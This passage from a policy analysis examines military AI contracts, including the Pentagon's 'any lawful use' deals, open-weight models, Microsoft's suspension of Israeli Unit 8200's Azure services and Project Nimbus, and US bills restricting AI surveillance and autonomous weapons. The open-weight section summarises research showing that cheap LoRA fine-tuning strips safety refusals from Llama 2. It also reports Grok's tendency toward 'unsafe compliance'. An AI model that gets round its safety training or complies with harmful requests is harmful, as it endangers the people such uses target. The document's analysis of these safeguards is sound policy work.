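The old pledges might not have prevented the April agreement. Google wrote the 2018 principles for projects with an identifiable purpose, but Gemini is a general-purpose model. Injuring people isn't its principal purpose, even if an officer uses it to choose targets. The surveillance pledge would have been a better basis for refusing, but Google might have said that it was selling a model, not a surveillance system.

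Google still turns down some military projects. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that would convert a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into digital instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google's entry advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was withdrawing, officially because of a lack of "resourcing". The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg, which broke the story the day after Google signed the classified agreement.

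The records don't prove that the review caused the withdrawal, and Google may also have been short of staff. But the timing suggests that an ethics review can still stop a project at Google, even without a published pledge against weapons. Turner, who had good reason to doubt the process, accepted that it apparently has "teeth that bite, at least sometimes".

Declining a project is a firmer safeguard than a contract clause, at least against the company's own involvement. Google makes that decision alone, before delivering anything, and the Pentagon can't breach it, so Google doesn't need to monitor a classified network or persuade a tribunal that "should" means "shall". Trump's June memorandum doesn't clearly apply to such refusals, because it concerns suppliers' power over systems that personnel already depend on.

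The Pentagon seems to have taken Google's refusals more seriously than the clause in its agreement. A March New York Times report, which Turner quotes, describes officials who were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven eight years earlier, and some worried that it would back out again. But the department was willing to sign a statement that it "should not" use Gemini for mass surveillance.

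However, a refusal doesn't stop the military from finding another supplier. After Google withdrew from Maven, Palantir took over the project, and The Decoder notes that the military has used it, with help from Claude, to select targets in the war with Iran. A company can also change its mind about the next project, as Google did about weapons work, and a company that withdraws quietly for lack of "resourcing" makes no public commitment that anyone could hold it to.

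General-purpose models create a further difficulty because the decision to supply them is separate from the decision about how to use them. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles. Its reviewers could examine a particular product in the drone contest, but for the April agreement they could examine only the broad category of "any lawful government purpose". As Turner argues, Google can't weigh the benefits of a use against its harms without knowing what the use will be.

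An officer with access to Gemini could, for instance, ask it to turn spoken orders into instructions for drones. The result would be far from the tested system the contest was meant to produce, and other engineers would have to connect it to real aircraft. But translating the orders is part of the same job, and the Pentagon wouldn't have to submit that use to Google's ethics reviewers first.

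## xAI and the suppliers of open-weight models

On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a Pentagon official confirmed that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply its Grok model for classified networks. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI didn't comment, and the text of the agreement isn't public. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, the same month, and its newer legal documents call it SpaceXSI.

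xAI doesn't seem to have asked the Pentagon for any limit beyond the law. Companies that release the weights of their models, meaning the trained parameters, could ask for limits but would have almost no way to enforce them. The Pentagon now has agreements with both kinds of supplier, which affects what every other developer can demand.

### The limits xAI places on other customers

xAI has a usage policy, though it wasn't written for armed forces. The version that SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect in August applies to "anyone using our Service". It bans critically harming human life, destroying property, espionage, developing weapons of mass destruction and making high-stakes automated decisions about people. It doesn't mention autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Almost any bombing campaign would violate the ban on destroying property, so either the Pentagon's agreement overrides this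 policy or xAI doesn't apply it to the military.

The company's terms for its other customers are stricter. For ordinary businesses, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let it monitor use, block requests without notice and end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (June 2025), which covers federal agencies that buy through GSA, requires the agency to follow the usage policy and lets xAI suspend access immediately if it suspects misuse or illegal activity. However, the agreement includes the usual duty to keep performing during a dispute, so an agency that contested a suspension could argue that xAI had to restore the service.

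xAI therefore already had standard wording for monitoring and suspension that it could have proposed to the Pentagon. It may have kept some of it in the classified agreement, although the xAI papers released in September contain no section on oversight. If it kept none, a military unit whose lawyers had approved ranking a city's residents by their likelihood of protesting could use Grok for the job, and xAI would have no contractual reason to object.

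### How the government vetted Grok

Several government offices had doubts about Grok before the Pentagon put it on classified networks. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a classified National Security Agency review from November 2024, which found security concerns with Grok that didn't apply to other models, including Claude. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok. Its concerns included weak guardrails and too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws).

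The Pentagon gave xAI an award anyway in July 2025. When reporters asked the following month how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models, an official cited "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok's problems up the chain of command. A GSA team had also circulated a report that described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok tended to comply with harmful requests when nothing outside the model stopped it.

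The Journal's account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and xAI may have since fixed some of these faults. GSA says it evaluated Grok thoroughly and followed its usual procedures. But offices with different jobs came to similar conclusions, so the concerns about Grok's guardrails were probably justified. They also matter for red lines, because if a model rarely refuses harmful requests, its training will do little to stop a forbidden use, and xAI's contract apparently doesn't make up for that.

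Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter on 15 March whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it tests other purchases, and wrote that it was unclear what assurances xAI had provided. Grok joined the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, on 31 August. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that it had clearance at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns whether the system can store such data securely, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

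The military was already using Grok for more serious work by then. In June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn filing that Grok was in use within Maven, the AI-assisted targeting programme. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes him as saying that Maven had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. His statement doesn't establish how much Grok contributed to those strikes, because Maven originally ran on Claude, which the military was still using in March. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was trying to protect an xAI data centre from a lawsuit over its gas turbines. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) adds that Stanley didn't say in the filing that Grok made battlefield decisions on its own.

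### The case for adding no limits

xAI's position is defensible. A supplier that sets no limits leaves them to the law and to accountable officials, as the Pentagon wants, and doesn't mislead anyone about its powers. Google's "should not" clause may lead the public to believe that Google is preventing mass surveillance, though it has no veto. Nobody would think that about xAI, so people who want a limit will know they have to get it from the government.

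The argument is weaker where officials keep their decisions secret, because voters and legislators can hold the Pentagon to account only if they know what it has agreed to and how it interprets the law. In a second letter, dated 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about its classified AI contracts except that they permit lawful use. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the Pentagon hasn't published the terms. xAI could publish its own agreement, or at least confirm that it has no special limits on military use. It has stayed silent, which makes its position less candid than the argument suggests.

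A supplier that sets no contractual limits still influences what its model does. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that companies can always nudge a model towards a particular view, which gives them "far too much control over our military systems". The Pentagon says it objects to suppliers having such control. A clause that lets the Pentagon use Grok for anything lawful doesn't remove xAI's influence over Grok's answers, and only testing would show whether that influence was a problem.

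### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives "lawful operational use" as the only condition on how the military will use the technology. The Pentagon also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which sounds like a rebuke to Anthropic.

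The first version of the announcement listed seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising details and that the Pentagon hadn't said how much it would pay, if anything. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) gives the standard as "any lawful use".

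The eight contracts may still differ greatly. OpenAI and Google, both on the list, had negotiated additional wording. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether he had offered any of them language that he had refused Anthropic. The answers would show whether the Pentagon objects to limits in general or only to Anthropic's.

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide much of the computing infrastructure, while Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. DW describes Reflection as a start-up making open-source AI, though Warren noted in July that it hadn't yet released a model. Emil Michael called open-source suppliers "a new effort here at the department", and said the Pentagon had learned that depending on any one partner was irresponsible.

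### What a developer gives up with the weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. When a customer runs it on its own computers, its requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't read them, run a classifier on them or cut off access. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presents this as an advantage, because customers keep control of their data, the weights and where the model runs. Palantir is installing Nemotron models on networks with no outside connection.

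The holder can then change how the model behaves. Refusals come from training, and more training can remove them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on one graphics processor for less than $200, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The retrained model refused about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that sharing raw weights would be "a big deal", because the government could then "do a lot more" than with access to the model alone.

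Downloaded weights also keep working after the licence ends. A licence can require the holder to delete them, but the developer can't check whether the holder has done so or made another copy. Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed Claude Gov model either, but it told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share its weights, and it could withhold the next model. A company that publishes its weights can withhold the next model from one customer only by withholding it from everyone.

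The developer could try to leave dangerous abilities out of the model. That might help with specialised knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, but scoring a city's residents from location data takes only ordinary programming and statistics, which a useful general-purpose model will have.

Open weights fit the White House's June memorandum very well, since a supplier that has handed over the weights can't disable or alter the customer's copy. The developer then has only a written licence and the possibility of suing. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it studied had published use restrictions in their terms of service or model licences, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

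### Meta's ban on military use

Meta's Llama models show that a licence can do little to prevent military use. Meta let almost anyone download the weights, but its acceptable use policy prohibited using them for "military, warfare" and espionage. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used a Llama 2 model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended the chatbot to help with intelligence and operational decisions.

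Meta responded that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its policy. ChatBIT was a breach of contract, so Meta could terminate the licence, which would oblige the researchers to delete the model, and sue them in California, where the licence requires disputes to be heard. But a Chinese military institute has little reason to obey an American court, and Meta had no access to the researchers' copy. The ban on military use also didn't make ChatBIT any harder to build.

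Llama's licence failed in the case where Meta most wanted to enforce it, though Reuters' report isn't evidence that Chinese forces relied on Llama in operations. The report described a research project that used a fairly small model, already more than a year old, and Meta reasonably pointed out that China was spending heavily on its own AI.

Three days after the report, Meta exempted American agencies working on defence and national security, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from its ban. Even without the exemption, a lawsuit probably wouldn't have stopped the Pentagon's use, because under federal law, copyright claims against the government go to a court that can award compensation but can't order an agency to stop copying.

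Meta extended its exception to several American allies in Europe and Asia in September 2025. In February 2026 its models were available on GSA's testing site for federal employees, according to The Wall Street Journal. Meta wasn't among the companies the Pentagon announced in May. The Chinese military, meanwhile, had less need of Llama. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the military's procurement notices mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January under a licence that doesn't restrict military use.

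### How other suppliers weaken a developer's position

A developer's power to insist on a limit depends largely on how much the Pentagon would lose without its model. In early 2026, defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, but xAI's agreement gave them a possible alternative. The Pentagon was also speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google, and administration officials insisted that both would have to accept "all lawful purposes".

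Each agreement made it riskier for the next developer to refuse. OpenAI accepted the standard but says it kept control of its safeguards. Two months later Google agreed to adjust its filters on request, on terms that Axios called more permissive than OpenAI's. Warren noted a New York Times report from May that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, which is sensible for any buyer but also makes it easier to refuse suppliers' conditions.

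This pressure is weaker when the alternatives are worse. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told The Wall Street Journal in February that he didn't consider Grok and Claude peers across the capabilities the military needs. In June the government called Grok "one of only four" proprietary models fit for its national security work, according to Gizmodo. With so few suppliers, the government would find it hard to ignore two or three that insisted on the same limit. However, xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the others' leverage would have depended on Grok being clearly worse.

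Open-weight models create a more permanent problem because the Pentagon can keep a copy indefinitely. A developer with red lines can therefore offer only its model's advantage over the best open one. That advantage may be valuable for planning a complicated operation, where better reasoning could save lives, but it matters much less for sorting location records, which an older model could probably do well enough. A ban on surveillance might keep Claude out of such a project without stopping the project.

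Having several suppliers could also make limits easier for the Pentagon to accept, because it could use each model for the work its developer permits. If Anthropic's contract bans a lawful task that the Pentagon can do with Grok or a Nemotron model, commanders still have a tool, and there is little danger of one company vetoing an operation. But the Pentagon continued to demand "any lawful use" after signing up eight suppliers, which suggests that it objects to the limits themselves as well as to depending on one company.

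## Cloud contracts with Israel's military: Microsoft, Google and Amazon

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. No developer is publicly known to have cut off a Pentagon user for breaking its terms. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli military under a 2021 contract called Project Nimbus, which reportedly forbids them to cut off a unit as Microsoft did. Microsoft's arrangement and Nimbus both cover general cloud computing, including storage and AI tools such as translation.

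### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It concerned Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how the unit moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and had a cache of leaked Microsoft documents.

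Before it used Microsoft's Azure cloud, Unit 8200 had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure, it could keep the calls of millions, and several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour". In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily. By July 2025 the company's Dutch data centres held about 11,500 terabytes of data from Israel's military, enough space for about 200 million hours of recorded calls. Dozens of army units bought Azure services, so it is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

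Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the archive. Other sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. These accounts can all be true, because an archive of nearly everyone's calls will contain both real plots and plenty of material that an official could use against an innocent person.

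Microsoft replied that it hadn't known of any surveillance of civilians on its services, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military first said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised, and later denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to believe, because Microsoft had already confirmed selling Azure services to the defence ministry.

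### Why Microsoft's first review found nothing

Microsoft had looked into its Israeli business a few months earlier. The Associated Press had reported that Israel's military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and that its use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to Fortune. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Ynetnews' *Microsoft aided Israel’s hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians* noted that Microsoft wouldn't name the firm and didn't directly address claims that OpenAI's technology had helped transcribe intercepted messages.

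Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government did on clouds that other companies ran. But neither limit explains why the review missed the archive, which was on Azure.

Part of the explanation may be that the reviewers were looking for something else, since their stated finding was about harm in Gaza. To connect a stored phone call to an airstrike, they would have had to know what intelligence officers did with the call. In its May statement, Microsoft said its terms banned harm to people and effects that the law prohibits, but it did not mention surveillance. It did not state publicly until August that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

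The review also depended on what employees were willing and able to say. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft later sent a team to Israel to examine, among other things, whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers in its governance department had left after this investigation. Microsoft announced that he was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth, according to The National (2026).

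Globes relied on unnamed sources, but its account is consistent with Microsoft's later statement that it would review how it manages security clearances in certain countries, so that employees understand how to handle the requirements. The statement suggests that some staff in Israel may have known things they believed they couldn't tell headquarters. OpenAI's cleared engineers could be in the same position at the Pentagon.

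### What Microsoft could examine and what it switched off

On 15 August 2025, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft and the lawyers examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They didn't open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't read their content in this kind of investigation. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that this evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

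Business records can show how much storage a customer buys, where the data is stored and which AI tools the customer pays for, but not whether 11,500 terabytes contain phone calls or satellite images. The Guardian's sources provided that information, and Smith thanked the newspaper because some of them knew things that Microsoft "could not access". Microsoft probably had the records on storage and AI services during its first review, but it had no reason to look at them closely and no one to explain what they meant.

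Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to the ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. He didn't name the unit. According to a Guardian extract reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel and still supplies the ministry with software, Azure storage and AI services such as translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the suspension "an important first step" and asked Microsoft to review all its business with Israeli authorities.

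Microsoft published a summary of the inquiry's final results in 2026, after the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked it in May to release the findings. Covington's findings were the same as in September. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, but the summary doesn't mention any evidence that the ministry offered in reply. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the summary also omits the departures in Israel, and that nobody at Microsoft or Covington established what the unit had stored.

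The unit had probably moved the archive before Microsoft acted. GeekWire reported that, according to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the data in early August, after the investigation appeared, and planned to put it on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. Microsoft's summary repeats the report of a planned transfer to a competitor, but no one has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there.

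Microsoft's ban worked partly as a safeguard, because Unit 8200 lost services it wanted to keep using. But the suspension came more than three years after the unit reportedly began storing calls on Azure. Although it ended Microsoft's part in the project, the unit probably kept its recordings.

### Project Nimbus

If the archive did go to Amazon, it went to a company with much less freedom to object. Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in 2021. It runs for an initial seven years and covers Israel's government agencies, security services and military. Biddle (2024) reported in *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services* that the defence ministry and the armed forces were customers, and that Israeli weapons companies had to buy cloud services from the two companies.

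The Guardian and its partners described the contract's terms on 29 October 2025. They had obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and had spoken to people familiar with the negotiations. The Wire summarises two demands that Israel imposed:

- Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service.
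- If a foreign court orders either company to hand over Israel's data, the company must secretly let Israel know.

The second demand is meant to work even when a court has ordered the company to keep quiet. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, called the method a secret "wink". The company would reportedly send Israel a small payment, and the amount would indicate which country had asked for the data.

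Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses denied evading any legal obligations, according to Slashdot's *Israel Demanded Google and Amazon Use Secret 'Wink' To Sidestep Legal Orders* (2025). Israel's finance ministry told the Guardian that it was baseless to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law, and declined to discuss the contract's terms. These replies mostly concern the wink and don't address the claim that the companies gave up the right to restrict Israel's use of their services.

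Google has also said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service. That could be true even if the leaked documents are accurate, because a customer can agree to terms and still get the supplier to promise not to enforce them. When Google signed the contract, its AI Principles still ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, but Google could do little to uphold that pledge if it had given up the power to act on violations.

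Israel understandably wanted the first term, because a government that moves its ministries' records onto a foreign company's servers needs to know that the company won't cut off access over a protest or a lawsuit. That is a reason to protect essential public services, but a contract could guarantee those and still let the supplier suspend a military unit's storage over mass surveillance. As reported, the Nimbus contract doesn't distinguish between essential services and military use.

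The Israeli military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse them with facial recognition, according to Guardian findings reported in November 2026 and summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. *Israel tog hjälp av Amazon för att identifiera palestinier* (Nordlund, 2026) reports that the photographs came from checkpoints where face scans are routine, and that the aim was to track and monitor Palestinians.

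This evidence is thinner than the evidence about Azure. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* calls the military documents behind the story "alleged". BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool* adds that it is unclear whether the system ever became operational or where all the images came from. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), a Cypriot summary of the investigation, reports that the military had told Amazon about the project. If that is right, Amazon would have known what the customer was doing without having to read its files or wait for a leak, and the Nimbus terms would still have barred it from restricting the use.

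### Why Microsoft could act

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender, so the defence ministry bought Azure under what the company calls "a standard commercial relationship". Microsoft had written the terms and could judge for itself whether a customer had broken them. It suspended the services on incomplete evidence, without having to prove a breach in court. Google or Amazon would be in breach of contract if they did the same. Globes reported that people in the industry believe the two companies' agreements contain protections that make it hard for either company to cancel unilaterally.

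Microsoft's rule is also broader than the red lines of the AI developers that supply the Pentagon. It bans mass surveillance of civilians in any country, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines on domestic surveillance protect only Americans. An archive of Palestinians' calls wouldn't have crossed either one.

But the right contract wasn't enough by itself, because Microsoft had not acted on the terms in the three years before the Guardian's report. Employee protests helped to bring about the May review, which cleared the company. In July 2025, 60 investors who together held $80 million of shares, a tiny stake in a company worth trillions, asked Microsoft to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. After the Guardian published specific allegations backed by documents, Microsoft took seven weeks to suspend the services.

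The reporting therefore seems to have been decisive, though the protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to ignore that reporting. Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military*, so it wasn't simply giving in to its staff. At Google, protests and resignations over Nimbus haven't changed the contract, and even a sympathetic executive would have had to break it to satisfy the protesters. Outsiders have had little success with Amazon. EFF wrote that the company didn't acknowledge its request for information.

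European law gave Microsoft another reason to act, because much of the data was in the Netherlands. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says Microsoft discovered that its subsidiary's activities had left the company open to possible prosecution in Europe. Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon keep the data in Israel, which Globes describes as a way to avoid exposing it to foreign regulation.

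Finally, Microsoft could afford to lose the business. In internal documents from 2023, it valued the partnership with Unit 8200 at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, while its revenue exceeds $280 billion a year. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The defence ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, probably on a smaller scale. Civilian agencies were leaving too, and the finance ministry had decided to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). Some of these customers would have left anyway, because the government has been moving its agencies to the Nimbus suppliers since 2021.

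### How far this carries over to the Pentagon

Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it had little other power over an American company. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier from its contractors' work, as it did with Anthropic. Smith explained the suspension by writing that Microsoft is a company and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". Amodei made a very similar argument five months later, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Microsoft has far more to lose in a dispute with the US government than in one with Israel, so its firmness with Unit 8200 is weak evidence of how it would treat an American agency.

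American policy has also been moving towards terms like those of Nimbus. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its contractual grounds for suspending a lawful project. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure that no supplier can cut them off. The Nimbus terms favour the customer even more in one respect, because the reported ban on restrictions applies whether or not the use is lawful, while the Pentagon's wording leaves a developer free to object to illegal uses.

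A developer would also learn less from its business records than Microsoft did. Storing millions of phone calls takes an enormous amount of space, which shows up on a bill, but getting a language model to write a program that ranks a city's likely protesters might take only a few requests. It is unclear whether a developer's headquarters would receive detailed usage figures from a classified network.

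Exposure by the press is harder to compare. An American official or cleared engineer who described a classified surveillance programme to a reporter could go to prison. But some of the most useful evidence against Unit 8200 came from Microsoft's commercial documents, and an American developer has similar documents. The political reaction might also be stronger in the United States, because Americans who learned that the military was ranking them could complain to their representatives in Congress, whereas most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections. A leak might therefore stop an American programme even if the developer was too frightened to suspend the service.

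Microsoft has since opened a channel for employees to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops or deploys its technology. This is the easiest part of Microsoft's response for a Pentagon supplier to copy, because it requires neither the Pentagon's consent nor access to its data. However, cleared staff couldn't put classified details into an ordinary company system, so they would still need a cleared manager to report to.

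## Proposals to make the limits binding

A statute could limit the Pentagon's use of every developer's models, which no single developer's contract can do. The companies that signed contracts for the Pentagon's classified networks in May all accepted "lawful" use in some form, so if Congress made a use unlawful, all those contracts would exclude it, including xAI's. The ban would also cover open-weight models, which the Pentagon can run without their developers' help.

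Senate Democrats started drafting such bans within two weeks of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Several introduced bills, and a Senate committee put a version with less specific surveillance limits into the annual defence bill. None of these limits had become law by 8 December 2026.

### Surveillance inside the United States

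In March Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", regardless of where the data came from. The defense secretary could not waive this ban.

If a military unit wanted to rank a city's residents by how likely they were to protest, the Pentagon's lawyers could say that the project protected a nearby base. But they would also need a reason for profiling each resident, and they could hardly have one for everyone in a city. The ban would probably still apply if the unit said it was looking for foreign agents, because the model would be profiling thousands of people nobody suspected of anything.

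Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, is more detailed. It covers using AI to "query, correlate, analyze" information about Americans as well as to collect it, so the Pentagon couldn't argue that searching data it already has isn't surveillance. The purposes it forbids include giving an American a "risk score, threat score, or other predictive assessment", which is almost exactly what the unit wants to do.

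Gillibrand's bill has an exception for warning of a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to military personnel or facilities. The unit could try to use it, but a general worry about unrest near the base wouldn't be enough. The bill also has a drafting flaw, since one clause bars the Pentagon from using AI "solely on the basis of" activity that the First Amendment protects, without specifying what it may not use AI to do.

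Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, looks like the strictest proposal. It bans uses of AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking anyone's location in the United States, unless a judge has approved it for that individual or the law otherwise requires it. The word "outcome" extends the ban to unintentional tracking, which OpenAI's "intentionally" leaves out. When Special Operations Command bought location data from a prayer app, it could say it wasn't trying to track Americans, but under Schiff's bill it couldn't have used AI on the data if doing so resulted in tracking them. The bans also apply in joint task forces, which Laperruque had identified as a possible gap in OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies.

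However, a later section of the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from all of these bans. An AI agent that analyzes location records on its own is arguably such a system. The same list exempts mines and unguided munitions, so Schiff probably meant the exemption to apply only to the bill's weapons rules. As written, it could undo much of the surveillance ban.

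Neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's includes a penalty or lets the people affected sue. Residents would still have to discover the ranking and persuade a court to hear them. But either bill would make the project much harder for the Pentagon's lawyers to approve, and a developer that learned of the project could refuse to help without breaking an "any lawful use" clause.

### Autonomous weapons

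Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". This is nearly the wording of Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon would again decide what was appropriate. A stronger provision would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023. That requirement would stay the same even if the directive were later loosened, a protection that OpenAI's published terms lack.

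The secretary could waive the weapons rules for a particular system for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that circumstances were extraordinary and that the system's rate of unintended results was no higher than the error rate of trained people doing the same job. The error-rate condition is close to Amodei's objection that today's models aren't reliable enough. But a secretary who considered the human judgement "appropriate" would not need a waiver.

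Gillibrand's bill leaves less to the Pentagon. It would ban developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from incoming attacks. Those systems could target only military objects, not people. For any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years.

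This would prohibit drones that hunt people inside a marked zone. It might also hinder defence against a missile attack like the one Michael described to Amodei. The exceptions cover the defence of bases, ships and similar platforms, so an autonomous system that protected cities might need its own vote in Congress. The military could request that vote years before an attack, which would be better than having to call a software company during one, but the gap shows how hard the exceptions are to write.

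The bills also differ on AI that only proposes targets. Schiff's bill exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. Gillibrand's would allow them only after testing, legal review and written approval from a senior official. The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed each category of system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. If that rule had been in force, the armed services committees should have received official notice of Claude's use in targeting. They might not have received notice about Grok, because it joined a category already in use.

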